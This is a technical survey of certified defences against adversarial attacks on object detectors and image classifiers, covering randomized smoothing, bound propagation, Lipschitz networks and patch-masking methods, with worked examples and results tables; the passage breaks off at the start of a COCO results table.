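# Certified defences for object detectors: guarantees, costs and evidence from driving

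## Object detectors, attacks on them, and what a certificate says

Object detection means finding every object of certain kinds in an image, drawing a rectangle around each one and naming it. Cars with automated driving functions use detectors to find pedestrians, vehicles and road signs, and railways, aircraft and robots use similar software. Modern detectors are deep neural networks, and someone who can alter the input can make them miss an object they would otherwise find. The alteration can be too small to see, or it can be a printed sticker.

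A certified defence tries to rule out such failures with a certificate, which is a proof that, for one given image, no change within a stated set can cause a stated failure. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presented the first certified defence for object detectors. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) still described the field as at an early stage.

### Boxes, labels and scores

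A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with its coordinates, a class label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The user sets a confidence threshold, and the detector drops every box that scores below it. The length of the list depends on the image, and may range from no boxes for an empty road to forty for a busy crossing.

An object detector produces far more candidate boxes than there are objects in the image. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent member of the widely deployed YOLO family of real-time detectors. One version of this detector's final stage produces 8,400 candidate boxes per image. Most score close to zero, but a single pedestrian usually gets several good, overlapping boxes. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza,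 2023) describes a version that discards low-scoring boxes and sorts the rest by confidence. The procedure then moves the top box to the final list, deletes every remaining box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats until no candidates are left.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two boxes overlap, as the area they share divided by the area they cover together. If a pedestrian's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67.

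A predicted box counts as correct, or a true positive, if its label is right and its IoU with a labelled box exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Any other predicted box is a false positive, and a labelled object without a correct box is a false negative. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold tends to raise recall and reduce precision, and average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off in one number.

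Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and the detector outputs five boxes:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AP is the area under a step curve that gives, for each level of recall, the best precision available at that recall or higher. In this example, the curve is at 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, at 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and at zero after that, because the detector never finds the fourth pedestrian. The area is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. With several classes, the overall score is the mean of the classes' APs.

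Benchmarks differ in how they calculate AP. The older Pascal VOC rule samples 11 levels of recall, which would give 0.68 here. The COCO rule samples 101 levels and also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Terven and Cordova-Esparza warn that these differences make scores on the two datasets hard to compare. AP@0.5 means AP at the single IoU threshold of 0.5.

### What attackers try to do, and with what

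An attack can hide an object, fabricate one or mislabel one. *TOG* (2020) demonstrates all three on a photograph of a person riding a bicycle. After the hiding attack, the detector finds neither the person nor the bicycle. The fabrication attack fills the image with high-confidence boxes that match no real object. The mislabelling attack makes the detector label both the person and the bicycle as buses, each with at least 95% confidence.

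These attacks affect the metrics differently. If an attacker hides the pedestrian whose box scored 0.90 in the table, recall falls from 0.75 to 0.50 and AP from 0.69 to 0.42. If the attacker fabricates one pedestrian with a score of 0.99, recall stays at 0.75 but AP falls to 0.48. A mislabelled pedestrian counts as both a missed pedestrian and a false positive in another class. The difference between hiding and fabricating a pedestrian matters more for a car than these AP values reflect, because a hidden pedestrian can lead to a collision and a fabricated one to needless braking.

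A threat model is the exact set of changes the attacker may make, and two kinds dominate the literature. The older kind allows a small change spread over all pixels. Pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, and the attacker adds a perturbation δ whose size may not exceed a budget ε. Under the l-infinity norm, the size of δ is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 1/255 lets every value move by one brightness step of an 8-bit image. Under the l2 norm, the size is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so the attacker can spread the budget across the image or concentrate much of it in one place. Chiang and colleagues certified against an l2 budget of 0.36, which allows about a twelfth of one brightness step per value if spread evenly over a 640 by 640 pixel image with three colour channels. Nobody would see that change, but the attacker would need access to the digital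 image between the camera and the network to make it.

A patch attacker instead replaces the pixels inside one region arbitrarily and leaves the rest of the image alone. An attacker can do this in the physical world by printing the patch and sticking it on something. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of stickers that make a model read a stop sign as a 45 speed limit. A patch hiding attack uses a patch to make the detector miss an object. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defines the threat model by the number of patches and their shape, size and location, for instance one square patch covering 2% of the pixels, anywhere over the victim object. It excludes patches that cover the object completely, since no detector or human could then find it.

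Neither threat model contains the other. Turning 1% of the pixels in a 640 by 640 image from black to white changes the image by 111 in l2 norm, about 300 times the budget of 0.36. Faint noise over the whole image changes pixels that a patch attacker is not allowed to touch. A certificate against one of these attackers therefore gives no protection against the other.

### The parts of a certificate

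Every certificate has the same general form:

*For every x′ in A(x), the output F(x′) has property P.*

Here x is one particular image, so a proof for one frame does not carry over to the next. A(x) is the threat model, the set of all altered versions of x that the attacker could produce. F is the complete system, including the defence, so anyone who retrains the network has to redo the proof. Unlike a test, a proof holds for every image in A(x), including those produced by attacks that nobody has invented yet or by an attacker who knows the defence in full detail.

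P is the part that varies most between papers. For an image classifier, which assigns one label to a whole image, P is usually that the label stays the same. Chiang and colleagues require that a box keep its label and that its IoU with the true box stay above 0.5, however the attacker uses the budget. *ObjectSeeker* uses a looser property, requiring only that some box with the right label cover more than a set fraction of the object. A box covering the whole 640 by 640 image would satisfy this for the pedestrian above, even though its IoU would be only 0.05. The property is therefore reasonable for ruling out complete disappearance, but it does not establish where the pedestrian is.

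Researchers score a defence by trying to certify every labelled object in a test set. Certified recall is the share of objects they certify, and they report it alongside clean performance, the accuracy on unattacked images. An object without a certificate may still be safe, because failing to prove it safe does not show that an attack exists. Certified recall is therefore a lower bound on recall under the worst allowed attack.

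A certificate computed on a deployed classifier does not show whether the answer is right, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*. It shows only that no allowed change to the input can alter the answer, so a confident mistake can get a certificate just as a correct label can. Researchers can also require the prediction to match the label on a test set, but there are no labels on the road. Certified recall measured on a dataset therefore carries over to traffic only as far as the traffic resembles the dataset, a statistical assumption that the proof does not establish.

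Some defences guarantee only that the system will either give the right output or raise an alarm. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, call this certified detection, where "detection" means noticing the attack, not finding objects. A system that always raises an alarm meets this definition, as *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) points out, so such certificates mean little without the false alarm rate. The survey by Xiang and colleagues adds that an attacker may be content to trigger the alarm constantly. Such an attacker could easily immobilise a car that stops at every alarm.

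### Certainty, confidence and mere testing

Some certificates are deterministic, meaning that the property always holds if the mathematics and the code are right. Bound propagation, which computes limits on a network's output layer by layer, gives deterministic certificates. Randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and aggregates the answers, gives certificates that hold with a stated confidence. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 noisy copies per image and obtained bounds that each hold with 99.999% confidence. The remaining 0.001% is the risk that an unlucky draw of noise made a bound too tight, and the attacker's skill doesn't affect it. A camera taking ten frames a second produces 100,000 frames in under three hours, so computing one bound per frame would, in the worst case, produce an occasional wrong bound. A wrong bound would do harm only if an attack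 happened to exploit that frame.

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) explains that probabilistic robustness requires a network to be robust with a probability of at least 1 − ε over the distribution of inputs. An attacker who chooses the input has no reason to follow that distribution.

An empirical defence is supported only by tests against known attacks. The most common one is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and train it on the attacked inputs. Brau and colleagues explain that this gives no guarantee because training should minimise the worst loss an attacker could cause, but the search for that worst case is only approximate, so a better search may find a more damaging attack. They note that researchers have repeatedly proposed defences and shown that they withstand known attacks, only for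 stronger or merely better-tuned attacks to weaken them.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine empirical patch defences with two certified ones, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. In a test with a single patch from one known attack, an undefended YOLOv3 detector scored an AP of 32% on pedestrians. ObjectSeeker raised this to 69%, and the best empirical defence, NutNet, raised it to 87%. The paper also tested adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence, and these substantially bypassed many of the empirical methods. Among those methods, SAC was easily bypassed, while PAD resisted the attacks well. NutNet was more vulnerable to them than DIFFender, which had scored far lower in the ordinary tests.

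AP under attack measures performance against the attacks in the test, while certified recall is a lower bound on recall under every attack in the threat model, including those nobody ran. Outside the threat model, a certified defence has no guarantee and has to be judged by testing, like any other defence. Brau and colleagues note that robustness and certifiability are logically independent, since one model can be hard to fool without any way to prove it, and another can have proofs that cover only tiny changes.

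### Why detectors resist proof

A classifier chooses one label from a fixed list. We can certify that choice by bounding how far any allowed change to the input can move the scores, then checking that the top score's margin over the runner-up is too large for such a change to erase. A detector has no single margin that we can check this way.

One obstacle to certifying a detector is that the number of outputs varies. Chiang and colleagues found that even when a detector finds the same objects in two noisy copies of an image, it may list them in a different order or add a box that shifts the others down the list. They had to decide which boxes in different runs corresponded before they could bound a particular one, such as "the third box".

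Box coordinates also complicate certification, because they are continuous and their errors combine. Suppose a detector places the pedestrian's 100 by 200 pixel box perfectly, and a proof shows that no attack can move any edge by more than 20 pixels. If all four edges move inwards by 20 pixels, the box shrinks to 60 by 160 and the IoU drops to 0.48, below the usual threshold.

Suppression also lets one box delete another. In the earlier example, the predicted box sits 20 pixels to the right of the pedestrian, with a score of 0.90 and an IoU of 0.67. Suppose a second candidate sits 60 pixels to the right of the pedestrian, with a score of 0.89. Its IoU is only 0.25 with the pedestrian but 0.43 with the first box. With a suppression limit of 0.4, the setting Chiang and colleagues used, NMS keeps the first box and deletes the second. If an attacker raises the second box's score to 0.91, NMS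 deletes the first box instead, even though that box has not changed. The remaining box overlaps the pedestrian too little to count as a detection, so the pedestrian becomes a false negative. A proof about one box must therefore also account for every other candidate that could delete it.

Removing NMS from a detector removes only part of the difficulty. The default output stage of YOLO26 produces at most 300 boxes, and its training matches each object to a single prediction. The network itself then avoids duplicates, and a proof must still account for this. The number of boxes above the confidence threshold also still varies from image to image.

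### From detector to brakes

In a conventional automated car, detection is the first of several stages. Cameras, and often LiDAR sensors that measure distance with laser pulses, deliver frames many times a second, and the detector turns each frame into a list of boxes. A tracker links boxes across frames into objects with a position and a speed, starting a track after a set number of detections and ending it after a set number of misses. A planner predicts where those objects will go and chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Attacks can also disrupt the stages after detection. *TrackFlood* (2026) describes an attack that overloads the tracker with boxes while leaving the running time of an NMS-free detector almost unchanged. A certificate normally covers only the detection stage, one frame at a time. The survey by Xiang and colleagues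 listed extending such guarantees to the complete driving system as an open problem.

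## How image classifiers are certified

An image classifier assigns only one label to each image, so researchers developed most certification techniques on classifiers before applying them to detectors. They mostly use randomized smoothing, bound propagation and Lipschitz networks to certify against small changes spread over the image, and masking to certify against patches. The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system both labels correctly and certifies, which corresponds to certified recall for detectors.

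### Randomized smoothing

For a classifier, randomized smoothing amounts to a vote. The procedure classifies many copies of the image, each with its own random Gaussian noise, and returns the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard certificate for this vote in 2019. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The winner cannot change as long as the l2 norm of the attacker's perturbation stays below

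R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 0.58.

The formula holds for every classifier because it assumes the worst possible one. A perturbation of size r shifts the cloud of noisy copies by r. The shifted cloud overlaps the old one, so only a limited share of the votes can change. The most votes change when the border between the two labels is a plane at right angles to the shift. The winner's share then falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). In the example, a perturbation of size 0.25 can lower the winner's share from 99% to 91% and raise the runner-up's from 1% to 9%. At size 0.58 both shares can reach 50%, so the guarantee ends there.

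Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so the procedure uses a conservative lower bound estimated from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, pA is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.25 is 0.62. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is 0.95, so a hundred times the computation increases the radius by about half. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) write in *LipNeXt* that certification usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, and that most evaluations have therefore used 1,000 test images or fewer. More noise would also enlarge the radius if the vote shares stayed the same, but they rarely do, because noisier images are harder to classify.

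A radius of 0.58 does not cover even a one-pixel patch, which can change a colour image by 1.73 in l2 norm. The method also votes on labels, so it must be adapted to protect a box, whose coordinates are numbers. The detector version takes a percentile of each coordinate instead.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a range that contains every value an attacker could produce. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, needs only arithmetic. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and an attacker who may move each by up to 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. Two neurons in a linear layer compute

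z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 2x₂.

The lowest possible z₁ is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and the highest is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. Because z₂ subtracts its second term, its lowest value uses the top of that term's interval, giving 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and its highest uses the bottom, giving 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A ReLU, a common nonlinear step, then sets negative values to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so its outputs h₁ and h₂ lie in [0.6, 1.0] and [0, 0.2]. Suppose the correct label's score exceeds the only other label's score by h₁ − 2h₂. This margin is at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so no allowed change can alter the label.

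Intervals lose information. If the lead were h₁ − 3.5h₂, the bound would be 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 and the proof would fail, although the true minimum is +0.1. The bound uses x₁ = 0.4 for the first neuron and x₁ = 0.6 for the second, but no input has both values. In a deep network, such errors accumulate from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

Developers can train a network to keep its intervals narrow, but this reduces accuracy and lengthens training. The first certified patch defence, published in 2020, worked this way. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) lists its clean accuracy as 47.8% and its certified accuracy as 30.8% against a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The defence was computationally infeasible on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

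Another approach is to compute tighter bounds on an already trained network. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, won the annual competition for neural network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2025. It bounds each neuron with linear functions, which keep track of inputs that several neurons share. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the problem into cases, such as one where a ReLU passes its input on and one where it outputs zero. This takes time. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) allowed the tool five minutes per image on four-layer networks with greyscale inputs of 28 by 28 pixels. Floating-point rounding errors can also make a deterministic certificate wrong. Le and Cao cite a benchmark aimed at these errors, on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong.

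### Lipschitz networks

A network's Lipschitz constant leads to a certificate without any search. Suppose the network has constant K, so that a perturbation δ moves its list of scores by a distance of at most K‖δ‖. The attacker gains most by lowering the top score and raising the runner-up by the same amount. If each moves by a, the list of scores moves by √2 × a and the gap between them closes by 2a, which is √2 times that distance. The label is therefore safe as long as √2 × K‖δ‖ is smaller than the margin m between the two scores, and the certified radius is

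R = m / (√2 × K).

With K = 1 and top two scores of 2.0 and 1.5, the radius is 0.5 / 1.41 = 0.35. Computing it takes one forward pass to get the scores, then a subtraction and a division.

It is difficult to keep K small and know it accurately. The constant for a series of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. If ten layers can each double a change, the bound is 1,024, even if no actual change would be doubled ten times in a row, and the radius shrinks accordingly. Designers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of one. Orthogonal matrices work well because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, but keeping a matrix orthogonal during training used to be slow. Hu and colleagues report that most such systems still had 32 million parameters or fewer.

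LipNeXt updates its matrices in steps that preserve orthogonality almost exactly, and corrects the small remaining error once per pass through the training data. Ordinary networks combine neighbouring pixels by convolution, a weighted sum over a small window. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, possibly also changing the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead. It has been scaled up to 2 billion parameters.

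On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. The best earlier Lipschitz network in the paper's comparison reached 52.3% and 40.7%, and it was trained with synthetic images, which LipNeXt did not use. A second LipNeXt, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% previously. Earlier methods had gained little from larger networks. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but increasing its depth from 64 to 128 layers brought no improvement.

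The loss of clean accuracy is still large. An undefended vision transformer, a standard type of image network, scores 84.8% on ImageNet in Xiang and colleagues' tests, nearly 28 points above LipNeXt. The certified radius of 0.14 covers a change of less than a tenth of a brightness step per value if the attacker spreads it evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image.

### Masking against patches

A patch attacker controls every pixel in one region, so limiting the size of the change is no help. PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with blank squares, or masks, so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of a 224 by 224 image, a grid of 36 overlapping masks of 64 by 64 pixels is enough. The defence works with any classifier and proceeds in two rounds:

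1. It classifies 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all copies get the same label, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it examines each copy whose label differs from the majority. It adds every mask in turn to that copy and classifies the results. If they all keep the copy's label, it returns that label. If no minority copy passes, it returns the majority label.

To certify a clean test image, Xiang and colleagues apply every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself, which produces 666 masked copies. If the classifier labels all of them correctly, no patch of the assumed size can make the defence return a wrong label.

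The proof relies on the fact that when a mask hides the patch, the masked copy is identical to a masked copy of the clean image, which the classifier has already been shown to label correctly. At least one first-round mask hides the patch, so at least one copy gets the right label and the copies cannot all agree on a wrong one. A minority copy with a wrong label fails the second round, because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the right label. If the right label is in the minority, the copy whose mask hides the patch passes the second round, because every added mask produces one of the 666 copies already checked. If the right label is in the majority, every wrong minority label fails and the defence returns the majority label.

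In 2021, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer reached 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The best earlier defence had reached 54.6% clean and 26.0% certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is sensitive to the threat model. On 500 test images, it was 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the pixels, 49.8% against any rectangle of that area and 45.8% against two such squares.

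Testing pairs of masks takes a lot of computation, but testing single masks cannot guarantee the correct label. The same patched image could come from a stop sign with a patch on its left side or a speed-limit sign with a patch on its right. Masking the left side gives "stop", and masking the right side gives "speed limit". The clean versions of both signs could pass a single-mask test, yet no defence can return both labels for the same patched image. With both sides masked, the two clean signs look identical, so the classifier gives them the same label and at least one of them fails the two-mask test.

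Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CertMask*, report 75.5% certified accuracy from a single round of masking, on ImageNet with a 2% patch. Their masks cover every possible patch position k times. When the masked copies of the image get different labels, CertMask returns the label that occurs exactly k times, or the majority label if there is none. The paper proves the coverage, but not that this voting rule returns the right label. With k = 6, six copies hide the patch and get the right label. If the patch leaves the right label on a seventh copy and gives all the others the same wrong label, the right label occurs seven times instead of six, and CertMask returns the wrong majority label. The theorems do not rule out such a patch, so the 75.5% is not proven in the way PatchCleanser's 62.1% is. The saving in computation is also doubtful, because the paper's formula gives 1,176 masks for this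 setting, while PatchCleanser needs at most 666 masked copies.

### Returning the right label or raising an alarm

PatchCleanser provides certified recovery, which means the system returns the right label despite the patch. Certified detection of an attack is a weaker guarantee because it also allows the system to raise an alarm instead.

Single masks are enough for an alarm. The simplest rule compares the label of the unmasked image with the labels of its masked copies and raises an alarm if any differ. Suppose all the masked copies of a clean image get the right label. If a patch then changes the label of the unmasked image, the copy that hides the patch still gets the right label, and the disagreement triggers the alarm. The system does not have to decide whether the original was the stop sign or the speed-limit sign.

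The simple rule cannot certify an image if even one masked copy gets a wrong label. Zhou and colleagues introduced HiCert for such images, and it also uses the classifier's confidence. HiCert certifies an image if every wrongly labelled masked copy has a confidence below a threshold. It raises an alarm if any labels disagree or if any masked copy has a confidence below that threshold. The copy that hides the patch is the same before and after the attack, so it triggers the alarm either because it has the right label, which contradicts the attacker's, or because its confidence is low.

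On ImageNet with a 2% patch, the simple rule certified 69.3% of the images. HiCert certified 82.0% at a threshold of 0.8, almost all of the 82.5% that the classifier labelled correctly. False alarms rose from 16.0% of the correctly labelled clean images under the simple rule to 48.6% under HiCert at that threshold, and to 83.4% at a threshold of 0.9. The share of images that were correct, certified and free of an alarm fell from 69.3% to 42.4% at 0.8 and 13.7% at 0.9. HiCert therefore protects more images by sending them to whatever fallback the alarm activates. That can be worthwhile at a staffed checkpoint, one of the uses its developers suggest, but a car needs a fallback that is practical to use often.

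When Zhou and colleagues ran an actual attack with a 2% patch, it defeated the simple rule on almost all of the uncertified ImageNet images, compared with more than a quarter of the uncertified traffic signs. The certificate therefore understated the defence's robustness more on traffic signs than on ImageNet.

Masking certificates also require a clean image to start from, but a camera frame may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual masking test can never certify a frame in which a patch has changed the classifier's answer. The classifier returns the true label for the masked copy that hides the patch, so the copies cannot all agree with the unmasked answer. PatchCleanser may still return the right label for that frame, but it cannot certify it.

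MRCert applies up to four masks at once to get around this. It checks that the returned label would stay the same for every image that differs from the observed frame by one patch. The unknown clean image is one of these, so it must receive the same label. Against patches 16 pixels wide on ImageNet, MRCert reached 35.1% certified accuracy on patched images, while PatchCURE, a successor to PatchCleanser, failed completely. The guarantee still depends on the frame containing at most one patch of the expected size.

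### Traffic signs and current accuracy

Traffic signs are hard for masking because a small symbol in the middle often decides the class. Speed limits of 30, 50 and 80, for example, look the same with the digits hidden. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tried PatchCleanser on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 classes of sign. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, had 96.1% clean accuracy under the defence but only 4.8% certified accuracy. On a smaller network, each of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59% of the images, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test got a certificate.

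Training on images covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the centre, raised the ResNet-50's certified accuracy to 60.0% but lowered its clean accuracy to 93.7%. The certification procedure did not change, so the proof still applies. Some pairs of masks probably hide a symbol completely, and training cannot recover the missing information.

The table sets these results beside the others. "Label" stands for certified recovery and "alarm" for certified detection.

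| Method | Source | Images and attack | Guarantee | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, radius 0.14 | Hu and colleagues | ImageNet, l2 | Label | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, radius 1 | Hu and colleagues | ImageNet, l2 | Label | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| PatchCleanser (2021) | Xiang and colleagues | ImageNet, 2% patch | Label | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet, 2% patch | Alarm | 82.5% | 82.0% |
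| PatchCleanser, mask-aware training | Saxena and colleagues | GTSRB, 2.4% patch | Label | 93.7% | 60.0% |
| Simple alarm rule | Zhou and colleagues | GTSRB, 2% patch | Alarm | 97.5% | 74.3% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | Zhou and colleagues | GTSRB, 2% patch | Alarm | 97.5% | 91.7% |

The rows do not form a ranking, because the l2 and patch figures concern different kinds of attack and the clean accuracy in the alarm rows does not account for false alarms. Even on GTSRB, the two groups used different networks, so the gap between 60.0% and 91.7% is not due only to the difference between returning a label and raising an alarm.

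### How much depends on the training seed

A number called the seed fixes the random choices made in training a network, such as its initial weights and the order of the training images. Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and tried to certify the same 100 images on each. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Their certified robustness, the share of the 100 images for which the verifier found a proof, averaged 54.3% at an l-infinity budget of 0.007, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a second task, finding frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation of certified robustness ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points depending on the budget.

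Le and Cao compared this spread with the largest improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, including LipNeXt. The improvements ranged from about 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Choosing the best seed afterwards does not reliably solve the problem. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves, the correlation between networks' results on the two halves was at least 0.97 for digits but as low as 0.31 for Mars frost.

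The experiment probably overstates the problem for the methods in the table. The networks were small, and Le and Cao trained them for accuracy alone, whereas LipNeXt's training rewards a certifiable margin. Le and Cao also chose budgets at which certified robustness drops from high to low. At those budgets, many images are close to the limit, so a slight change in the network can determine whether an image gets a certificate. These results don't show how much LipNeXt or PatchCleanser would vary.

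A certificate for one trained network stays valid however networks trained from other random seeds perform. The seed matters when comparing methods, and when a manufacturer retrains a network and expects the same certified accuracy. LipNeXt's lead of half a point over its best predecessor at the smaller radius could easily be chance. Saxena and colleagues also trained each network only once, but their gain is more convincing because certified accuracy rose by more than 50 points on both networks they tried.

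## Median smoothing: bounding how far a box can move

Box coordinates from different noisy copies of an image rarely agree exactly, so a smoothed detector cannot combine them by vote, as it can with labels. Chiang and colleagues instead run an existing detector on many noisy copies and return the median of each coordinate, together with a range that the median cannot leave under any attack within the budget. They treat the whole detector, including non-maximum suppression, as one function from images to numbers, so the detector needs no retraining and the proof does not have to track which candidate boxes are removed.

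### Why averaging gives loose bounds

Averaging each coordinate over the noisy copies would be simpler, and a certificate for the average exists. It uses only the average g and the lowest and highest values the coordinate can take, l and u. A perturbation with an l2 norm of ε can move the average no lower and no higher than

l + (u − l) × Φ(Φ⁻¹((g − l) / (u − l)) ± ε/σ).

Chiang and colleagues certify against ε = 0.36 with noise of σ = 0.25, so ε/σ is 1.44. If the left edge of a pedestrian's box averages 320 in an image 640 pixels wide, the formula only bounds the average between 48 and 592, which is almost no guarantee. The range would be the same even if the detector placed the edge within a pixel of 320 in every noisy copy, because the formula must also hold for a detector that outputs 0 for half the copies and 640 for the other half. The guarantee is weakest for objects in the middle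 of the image, and an edge that averages 64 has a smaller range of 2 to 360.

### The percentile lemma

The median allows a bound that depends on how closely the answers cluster. Let Q(x, p) be the p-th percentile of a coordinate over noisy copies of the image x, with p written as a fraction, so that Q(x, 0.5) is the median. For every perturbation δ with an l2 norm below ε,

Q(x, a) ≤ Q(x + δ, p) ≤ Q(x, b),

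where a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

For the median, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, so a = Φ(−1.44) = 0.075 and b = Φ(1.44) = 0.925. The median on the attacked image must therefore lie between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles on the clean image. If the pedestrian's left edge is normally distributed with a mean of 320 pixels and a standard deviation of 5, the certified range is 313 to 327.

Let t be the 92.5th percentile of the edge's coordinate over noisy copies of the clean image. The proof classifies each noisy copy by whether its edge lies at or to the left of t, which is true of 92.5% of the clean image's copies. By the same argument as for classifiers, a perturbation of size 0.36 can lower that share to Φ(1.44 − 1.44), or 50%, at worst. At least half the edges still lie at or to the left of t, so the median cannot move to the right of t. The lower bound follows in the same way.

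A few extreme outputs can shift an average a lot but hardly affect a percentile such as the median. The median also works for labels, which the method treats as a fifth coordinate. In COCO's numbering, "bicycle" comes between "person" and "car", so averaging the numbers for "person" and "car" would give the number for "bicycle". The method certifies a label only if its upper and lower bounds are equal.

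### From noisy copies to a certified box

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 amounts to 64 brightness steps out of 255, far more than a detector trained on clean photographs can handle. Chiang and colleagues therefore put a denoising network in front of the detector. The lemma holds for any function, so it covers the denoiser and the detector together.

The lemma also requires a fixed set of numbers, but a detector's list of boxes changes. The method therefore divides the boxes into bins, sorts them within each bin, and gives each box a slot according to its rank. A bin can hold all boxes with the same label, or all boxes whose centres fall in the same cell of a 3 by 3 grid. With bins by label, a dog detected in only some of the noisy copies cannot shift the cars to different slots. The method fills empty slots with infinity, which would make an average useless but leaves most percentiles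 usable.

The true percentiles are unknown, so the method estimates them from 2,000 copies. The 7.5th percentile should fall near the 150th lowest value, but an unlucky sample could put it lower. To be 99.999% sure of each bound, the method uses the binomial formula to choose more extreme values, roughly the 100th lowest and 100th highest. A slot must therefore contain a box in at least about 95% of the copies. If it's empty more often, its upper bound is infinite and the method cannot rule out that an attack makes the box disappear. With 2,000 copies and this noise, the method cannot certify any perturbation size above about 0.63, however steady the boxes are, because the required percentile would lie beyond the most extreme sample.

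Each of the four box coordinates now has a lower and an upper bound. The possible box with the lowest IoU against the labelled object has every coordinate at one of its two bounds, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 combinations. If the bounds are so wide that the left and right edges could meet, the lowest IoU is zero. Otherwise, the method computes all 16 IoUs, and the box counts as certifiably correct if the lowest exceeds 0.5.

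A shift of a given number of pixels lowers the IoU more for a small object than for a large one. In the earlier example of a 100 by 200 pixel pedestrian, every edge had to shift by 20 pixels to bring the IoU below 0.5. For a more distant pedestrian of 20 by 40 pixels, 4 pixels are enough.

### Results on COCO

Chiang and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 images from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. They mainly used YOLOv3, but also tested the best configuration with Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which first propose regions and then classify them. Certified AP is a lower bound on AP under the worst attack within the budget. All figures use an IoU threshold of 0.5, and every smoothed version in the table sorts boxes by location.

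| Detector | Denoiser | Bins | AP before smoothing | AP after smoothing | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
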